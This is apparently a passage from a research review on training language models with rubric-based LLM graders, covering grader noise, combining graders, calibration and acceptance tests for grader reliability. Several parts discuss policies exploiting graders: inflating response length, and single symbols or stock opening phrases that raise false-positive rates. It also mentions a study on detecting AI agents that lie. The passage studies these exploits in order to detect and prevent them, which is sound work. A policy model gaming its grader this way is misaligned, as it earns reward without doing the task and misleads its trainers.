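*QUBRIC* (2026) found that the choice of grader mattered less. With the same prompts, rubrics and starting policy, a 32-billion-parameter grader, a 235-billion-parameter grader and a proprietary frontier model trained policies of similar quality. *QUBRIC* argues that a grader's consistency and ability to distinguish responses matter more than its general capability. The training data may also help explain the similar results, since *QUBRIC* designs prompts and rubrics together and selects prompts the policy can learn from. If this process makes the rubrics clearer, graders would have less room to differ.

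### Why a grader with high agreement produced long responses

GPT-OSS-120B agreed with a panel of stronger models on about 92% of verdicts in the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, but the policy that Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained with it scored below the untrained model on the short test. The length limit explains most of that low score, because 97.0% of the policy's responses reached it. With the longer limit, the policy scored 0.322, third among the five. The short test used only 1,000 of the 3,931 prompts in the main test, but the untrained model scored similarly on both.

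It doesn't explain why the responses became so long, though the scoring method may have contributed. Mahmoud and colleagues measured agreement on separate verdicts, while here the grader read an unweighted list of criteria and returned one rating, without an explanation and with little or no reasoning. High agreement on separate verdicts doesn't establish that these single ratings are accurate.

But separate verdicts don't prevent long responses either. Mahmoud and colleagues used them with the same grader, and their medical policy's responses also became nearly three times as long as the original model's. Here the average rose similarly, from 1,610 to 4,742 characters. Both sets of rubrics mainly reward including content, which favours longer answers.

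The training setup probably made the problem worse. It cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, so a policy had little reason to finish within the limit unless the grader penalised incomplete answers. Gemini apparently penalised these more than other graders did, since its policy reached the limit far less often. A length penalty is a simpler remedy than a new grader. With GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the average length from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score on the short test from 0.296 to 0.314.

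### Combining two graders

A plain average of two graders' ratings did not beat the better grader alone. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues averaged the ratings of Gemini and DeepSeek, the policy scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 achieved with each grader alone.

They then changed the average in two ways. The first change gives more weight to the more confident grader. They calculate each grader's expected rating $E$ and variance $V$ from the probabilities it assigns to the ratings 1 to 5, then weight its expected rating by $1/(1+V)$. Suppose one grader is certain of a 4 and the other is evenly split between 2 and 4. The second has an expected rating of 3 and a variance of 1, so it gets half as much weight as the first, and the combined rating is 3.67 instead of 3.5.

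The second change removes disputed responses. If the two ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale (1.2 points), the response gets the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group. Its advantage is then zero, so it has no direct effect on the update.

When DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini were used together, confidence weighting alone gave a score of 0.330, lower than either grader on its own. Also removing disputed responses raised the score to 0.364, or 0.355 after regrading, the highest under both test graders. The two graders cost $4.46 per run, about a quarter of the cost of GPT-4o.

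Most of the removed responses were ones that GPT-4o-mini rated higher than DeepSeek did. In additional runs with a newer DeepSeek model, this was true of 99.6% of them. One rubric required a statement that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. A response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Removing that response prevents the high rating from reinforcing it, but also discards DeepSeek's low rating, which could have trained the policy to avoid such answers.

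Part of the improvement to 0.364 may be due to chance. With Gemini and DeepSeek, raising the threshold from 30% to 35% of the scale reduced the share of removed responses only from 5% to 2%, but the score on the short test dropped from 0.330 to 0.273, well below the 0.314 without any removal. Variation between training runs is a likely cause, because such a small change in the data shouldn't have such a large effect. On GPQA-Diamond, the combined method scored 41.2%, compared with 40.6% for the best single grader, a difference that is not statistically significant.

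Leung and colleagues suggest reducing noise by choosing graders that agree closely or by combining graders that disagree. The first option is risky because models often make the same errors. Removing responses on which two graders disagree doesn't help when both make the same mistake.

### Differences between responses and the grader's own noise

GRPO needs reward differences that reflect the responses rather than the grader's variation between calls. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) call this property discriminative reliability in *Thomson*. They measured it while developing rewards for Thomson, a family of models for legal, tax and news work.

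The test takes several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts and scores every response several times with the same grader and settings. The variance among scores for the same response is the noise, $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. The team then draws one score per response at random, as in training, and measures the variance across responses to the same prompt, $\sigma^2_{\text{total}}$. Because this total includes the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

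$$\text{SNR} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} - 1}$$

Suppose a grader's scores for four responses would average 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 over many calls. These averages have a standard deviation of 0.129. If repeated scores for the same response have a standard deviation of 0.13, the ratio of the first standard deviation to the second is about 1. With normally distributed errors, grading each response once then puts two neighbouring responses in the wrong order about 29% of the time. If the standard deviation of repeated scores falls to 0.05, the ratio rises to 2.6 and the wrong order occurs about 8% of the time.

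Agreement between repeated gradings measures only the grader's noise. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a grader judge ten fixed responses ten times each and found 98.3% agreement on whether they met the criteria. That is very little noise, but the figure doesn't show how much rewards differ between responses. Like KR-20, the signal-to-noise ratio can fall if the policy's responses become more alike, so a value measured before training may be too high later.

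Chen, Parker and colleagues use the ratio to reject noisy combinations of model, prompt, reasoning effort and number of criteria per call. They report that it predicted whether a reward would rise during training. But a reward can rise because the policy exploits the grader. A grader that always gives long responses an extra 0.2 could have a high ratio, because its bias is consistent. They therefore treat the ratio as a first screen and still rely on domain experts to judge whether a reward measures the right thing.

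### Item response weighting and calibrated rewards

A team can also keep the grader and change how it converts the verdicts into a reward. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* replaces the weighted sum of verdicts with an estimate of the response quality that best explains the pattern of verdicts. A small network uses the prompt and each criterion's text to predict that criterion's difficulty and discrimination, and training updates the network with new verdicts.

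With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, this method raised the average share of criteria met across four datasets by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each setting had only one training run. The method reduced ties for all three policies, by 2% to 58% depending on the dataset, which is further evidence that fewer ties don't guarantee a better policy. A version that needed less grading because it used only the most informative half of the criteria came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric.

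The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality and that, given this quality, the verdicts are independent. In the paper's data, the estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Much of the rest came from criteria with similar wording. The first assumption is harder to accept when one criterion matters for its own sake, such as telling a patient to get urgent help. If responses that meet this criterion are otherwise no better than those that don't, the method gives it little influence, whatever weight the rubric's writer chose. The average results did not show this problem, since the score with the rubrics' own weights also rose by 1.7 points.

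In simulations with a noisy grader, it stayed closer to the correct advantages than plain scores did when errors affected only some criteria. Plain scores did better when the grader was lenient towards long responses or when random errors affected all criteria equally. Leniency towards long responses is more worrying because a policy can exploit it.

Calibrated rewards replace the yes-or-no verdict with the probability that a response is correct. A grader is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the responses it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added component trained to choose between listed options. They asked the model whether each mathematics answer was correct, averaged the probability over both orders of the options, and adjusted it with two parameters fitted on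 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with each of several rewards and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

| Reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary output probabilities of the same base model, adjusted the same way | 75.5% |
| Calibrated reward | 76.8% |
| Comparison with the answer key | 76.9% |

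The calibrated reward matched the answer key without using reference answers. Its average calibration error on the policy's own responses was 7.4 percentage points, about half the 14.1 points for the same base model's ordinary probabilities. But the policy trained with the calibrated reward led the one trained with those probabilities by only 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to +3.1), so the experiment doesn't establish that better calibration led to a better policy.

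There are reasons to expect a small effect. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the policy could not learn much from either reward. The two-parameter adjustment also changes only the gap between two answers' probabilities, never which one is higher. Standard GRPO would cancel part of that change, but Dr. GRPO, the variant that Agnihotri and Kapoor used, does not.

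Calibration also depends on having labelled answers that resemble the policy's. When the policy was trained only on problems it mostly failed, the reward model gave its answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The resulting policy scored 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained with the answer key, but one run per reward is too few to tell whether that difference is real. The study covers only mathematics and one small policy, and it comes from the company that built the reward model.

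A team grading by rubric could use a calibrated probability for each criterion, which would break ties much as ratings do. The main obstacle would be the lack of labels for individual criteria, as with corrections for known error rates.

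## Setting and reporting a reliability standard

After choosing a grader and a verdict format, a team has to decide whether the grader is reliable enough to train with. There doesn't seem to be an accepted standard for this. Official guidance covers tests of finished models, and the two most detailed proposals from researchers specify what to report but not how good the results have to be.

### What the existing proposals require

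NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". It invited comments on a draft of voluntary practices until March 31, 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is backed by nine countries and the European Union. It recommends validating automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample and checking the grader for bias and calibration. These recommendations include no minimum score and are meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests, not for developers who use a grader's verdicts as rewards.

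*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge, grouped into five cards. One card covers a prototyping stage much like a codebook pilot. Gupta and Joshi wrote their reporting protocol for training, and each item addresses a problem in one of the studies they surveyed.

| | *LLJ Cards* | Gupta and Joshi's protocol |
|---|---|---|
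| Intended use | Mainly evaluation, with training as one listed use | Training |
| Pilot | Yes, with random and difficult cases | Not included |
| Evidence about errors | Tests of validity and reliability that the user chooses | Both error rates, or J with an interval |
| Timing | Before use, with a plan for re-evaluation if conditions change | On the policy's outputs at the start and end of training |
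| Attempts to fool the grader | Suggested | Required for graders that are models |
| Independent check on the reward | Not specified | A trusted reward reported beside the training reward |
| Pass mark | None | None |

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that how much agreement is enough depends on the task, and that even moderate agreement may be acceptable if it matches the state of the art. That is too permissive for a reward, because a policy may still be able to exploit the best grader available. Plesner and colleagues advise putting precision first, which means avoiding false positives, while Rad and colleagues advise maximising J, which weights the false positive and false negative rates equally. Gupta and Joshi leave this disagreement open, but any pass mark would have to settle it.

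### What training studies report

Some studies report no check of the grader's accuracy. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics based on about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model's score on held-out rubrics rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, but the same grader, GPT-OSS-20B, produced the rewards, the scores for choosing a checkpoint and the final scores. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure agreement with people or between graders, and that the held-out score can't rule out exploitation. Their safeguards, such as low-temperature grading and zero reward for unreadable verdicts, can make grading more consistent without making it more accurate. Gains of 8 to 9 points on two multiple-choice science tests are better evidence that the trained model learned something useful,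 although they come from a single run.

*Autorubric* reports results from a second grader. Under Gemini 3 Flash, which had supplied the rewards, the average score on 81 validation prompts rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. Under GPT-5.4-mini it rose by 0.023 (p = 0.243), which the paper calls inconclusive. The models wrote new responses for the second grader, so the smaller gain could come from either the responses or the grader. Giving both graders the same saved responses would have isolated the grader's effect. The first gain is also probably too high, because the researchers used those 81 prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints.

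Two other teams compared their graders with people on outputs from more than one stage of training. For *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, two of its authors judged 664 criteria in 100 responses, ten from each of ten checkpoints between steps 20 and 200. The grader agreed with 89.3% of their verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76. Because the paper pools the checkpoints and both kinds of error, we can't tell whether the grader became more lenient towards the end. Separate error rates for each checkpoint would have been imprecise, since each had only about 66 verdicts.

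*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports grading errors by type, separately for answers from before and after training. People checked 100 answers from each stage. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, compared short factual answers with a reference answer, which is easier than applying a rubric.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between grader and people | 89% | 95% |
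| Correct answers that the grader failed | 11 of 56 | 5 of 64 |
| Wrong answers that the grader passed | 0 of 44 | 0 of 36 |

The team took the absence of false positives as evidence that the policy had not exploited the grader. That reading is reasonable, but 44 and 36 wrong answers are too few to show that the false positive rate was very low.

### The argument over a common cut-off

Studies that only evaluate models sometimes do set a pass mark. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) required a model judging whether an AI agent had lied to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 with human labels and a false positive rate of at most 15%. The judge had to meet both limits on each of two sets of 30 items, and people labelled the second set only after the team had finalized the grading prompt. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed.

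The "false positive rate" in that study is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people reject. If 90% of responses meet a criterion, a grader that passes every response has a false positive rate of only 10%, which is under the 15% limit, even though it wrongly passes every response that doesn't meet the criterion. This grader would fail the kappa requirement, because its kappa is zero. Thirty items are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.831 on the second set, but the true value could be about 0.6, which would fail.

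Agreement between people can serve as the benchmark instead. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI agents design software specifications, two reviewers independently made 852 criterion verdicts. Kappa was 0.75 between the reviewers and averaged 0.74 between a single model verdict and a reviewer. This comparison is fairer than one with pooled human labels, because He and colleagues found that pooled labels can make a grader look as good as people when the people disagree. But matching human agreement is a weak standard for a vague criterion, because if two reviewers agree no better than chance, a grader that guesses will agree with them as well as they agree with each other.

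Both the reviewers and the single model verdicts would fail a cut-off of 0.80. Supporters of a common cut-off could reasonably call that result useful, because it would prompt the team to examine the rubric's wording before training a policy on it. A common cut-off also lets readers compare studies and stops a team from deciding after a disappointing test that 0.65 was enough.

However, graders with the same coefficient can affect training very differently. Suppose 50 of 100 responses meet a criterion. One grader's only errors are passing ten responses that don't meet it, and another's only errors are failing ten that do. Both have a kappa of 0.80 and an alpha of about 0.80. If the errors are systematic, a policy can learn to get undeserved credit from the first grader, but with the second it can often learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejections, as it did in the experiments by Egashira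 and colleagues.

A grader with unchanged error rates can also fall below the cut-off just because the policy has improved, since this changes the prevalence of met criteria. An unweighted average of a rubric's coefficients ignores how much each criterion counts towards the score. If five minor criteria have an alpha of 0.90 and the main one has 0.30, the average is 0.80, even if the main criterion carries two-thirds of the weight. A coefficient measured before training also puts no upper limit on how often the policy will later trigger a rare grading error.

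Reliability requirements tied to a grader's use can take into account both the rubric's weights and the rest of the reward. Since random errors scale each weight by J, a criterion with a weight of 5 needs a J above 0.54 to count for more than one with a weight of 3 and a J of 0.9. When *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* replaced its grader, GPT-OSS-20B, with the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the policy's average accuracy in mathematics fell from 72.5% to 71.0%, still above the 69.0% achieved with ordinary rubric rewards. That reward also included a check of the final answer, so the result doesn't justify using a weak grader when its verdicts are the whole reward.

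A team can adjust such requirements to fit its results, but writing the limits down before anyone labels the test cases prevents most of this. Alpha is still the right measure in a pilot, when independent people apply a new criterion and there are no gold labels yet, and 0.80 is a sensible default there. Once gold labels exist, separate limits on the false positive and false negative rates are more useful than a common coefficient.

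### An acceptance test for one criterion

Suppose a criterion that recurs across many medical prompts requires the response to tell the patient to get urgent help. Wrongly crediting it could reinforce dangerous advice, so the team wants to show with 95% confidence that the grader's false positive rate is below 5%. Only responses that truly fail the criterion can show this. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of no errors in $n$ such cases would be $0.95^n$. For that probability to be at most 5%,

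$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

The grader must therefore judge 59 unmet cases without an error. For a smaller sample of $n$ cases with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. In *Beyond Reasoning*, the false positive rate could be as high as 6.6% based on the 44 wrong answers from before training, and as high as 8.0% based on the 36 from after training. The limit rose because the improved policy gave fewer wrong answers to test. Pooling all 80 lowers it to 3.7%, but this assumes that the rate didn't change during training, which was the question being tested.

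Demanding a perfect score would reject many good graders. The team can allow a few errors if it tests more cases:

| Errors allowed | Unmet cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 70% |

The team has to choose a row before the test. If it kept adding cases until the grader passed, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

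People have to label responses to find the unmet ones. To find 59, they would have to label about 148 responses if 60% meet the criterion, 295 if 80% do, and 590 if 90% do. The met responses in the same sample can be used to test the false negative rate, for which a looser limit may be acceptable. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 15%, the grader can make at most three errors on 50 met cases. Passing both tests gives at least 90% confidence that both limits hold, and therefore that J is above 0.80.

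Under the strictest version of the standard, a good grader can fail because of one wrong human label. So a reviewer should settle each disagreement between the grader and the human labeller without seeing which verdict came from the grader. The reviewer should also check some of the agreements, because the grader and the labeller may have made the same mistake.

The 59-case test can easily miss a rare exploitable error. Suppose a grader's only false positives are triggered by a phrase that appears in 1% of responses that don't meet the criterion. That grader would pass the test 55% of the time.

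### Why responses to the same prompt count for less

These calculations treat the cases as independent. If a prompt leads the grader to misread one response, it may well misread others for the same reason. With $m$ cases per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, a team needs more cases by a factor of roughly

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The correlation of 0.53 across eight responses that Gupta and Joshi cite gives a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, which raises the 59 cases to about 278. Similarly, 64 unmet responses from eight prompts are equivalent to about 14 independent ones, so a perfect score on them would only show that the false positive rate is below about 20%. The factor is a rough guide, especially for rare errors, and the correlation may differ for language-model graders. Taking one response per prompt avoids the need for this adjustment.

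Testing every criterion in the medical set from Gunjal and colleagues separately would take almost nine million cases in which a criterion is not met. A team therefore has to group similar criteria, such as all those that require a warning, and sample prompts at random within each group. The result applies to the group as a whole, so one badly worded criterion can go unnoticed.

### A procedure and its costs

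The following procedure combines the evidence from training with methods from content analysis. The costs assume 7.5 criteria per prompt, as in that medical set, and ten groups of similar criteria.

| Step | Status | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot the rubric | Borrowed from content analysis | 600 human verdicts per round (two people, 40 responses) |
| Measure both error rates for each group of criteria | Proposed as an acceptance test; experiments with injected errors support measuring both rates | About 1,480 human verdicts if 60% of criteria are met |
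| Try to fool the grader | Proposed as an acceptance test; a few studies have tested repairs during training | Model calls only |
| Measure the error rates again on current outputs | Proposed; borrows its repeated checks from content analysis | About 2,950 human verdicts each time if 80% are met |
| Keep an evaluator outside the reward | Tested as a way to detect exploitation | 6,750 model verdicts per check (three models, 300 prompts) |
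| Follow stopping rules written in advance | Early stopping partly tested; these rules proposed | No labels until a final test on new prompts |

Two pilot rounds, the first measurement and one repeat require 5,630 human verdicts, or about 94 hours at a minute each. RAND, a US research organisation, found that automatic grading with a single rubric sometimes matched nonexpert graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. At a ratio of a thousand to one, the human checks would cost as much as 5.6 million model verdicts, enough for more than two passes over the 20,000 medical prompts. For a run like the one in *Autorubric*, where grading cost only about $12, the full procedure would be too expensive relative to the grading. A small team could instead test only the most heavily weighted groups.

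A criterion whose alpha is still below 0.667 after two pilot rounds should be dropped or split. Nobody seems to have tested whether a rubric that passes such a pilot trains a better policy. After the pilot, the grader's acceptance test has to use the exact prompt and format that will supply the reward. RAND found that splitting a rubric into separate criteria consistently gave worse results than simpler methods, so a grader that is accurate in one format may not be accurate in another.

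Researchers can try to fool the grader without human labels, because an empty response or a lone colon clearly doesn't meet a criterion that requires content. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false positive rate to 14.6% for GPT-4o and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. Yet Qwen2.5-72B passed none of the 80 wrong answers in *Beyond Reasoning*. The tasks and grading prompts differed, but a grader that rejects ordinary wrong answers evidently won't always reject such tricks. Only seven of the studies in the survey tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

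Measuring error rates only at the start and end of training, as the reporting protocol specifies, can reveal exploitation too late to prevent it. In the runs by Wang, Hao and colleagues, most of the exploited features spread widely within 100 steps. To limit human labeling, developers can run the outside evaluator every 25 steps, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, and ask people for new labels when its scores and the training reward diverge. Regrading a frozen set of anchors between these checks can detect changes in the grader.

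The outside evaluator must not supply rewards and should preferably come from a different developer than the training grader. Since the two may still share weaknesses, people should also read some of the highest-scoring responses at each check. If the team uses the evaluator to choose a checkpoint, that checkpoint's score will tend to be too high, as in *Autorubric*. The final test then needs new prompts and ideally another grader.

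One stopping rule could end the run when the outside evaluator's score hasn't improved for three checks while the training reward has kept rising. A rule like this would have helped in the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues graded with GPT-4o-mini, but the choice of three checks is untested. Another rule could pause training when the grader's false positive rate is clearly above its limit. Suppose the limit is 5%. If the grader passes 9 of 60 unmet cases, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 27%, which is entirely above the limit, so training should pause. If it passes 4 of 60, the interval is about 2% to 16%, and the team needs more labels before it can decide.

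The team should also have the evaluator compare responses from the current policy and the original model without showing it the rubric. If it prefers the original model's responses, people should read a sample of both before training continues. If they also prefer the original model's responses, the rubric probably omits or underweights something important, and the team must revise it and run the pilot again.
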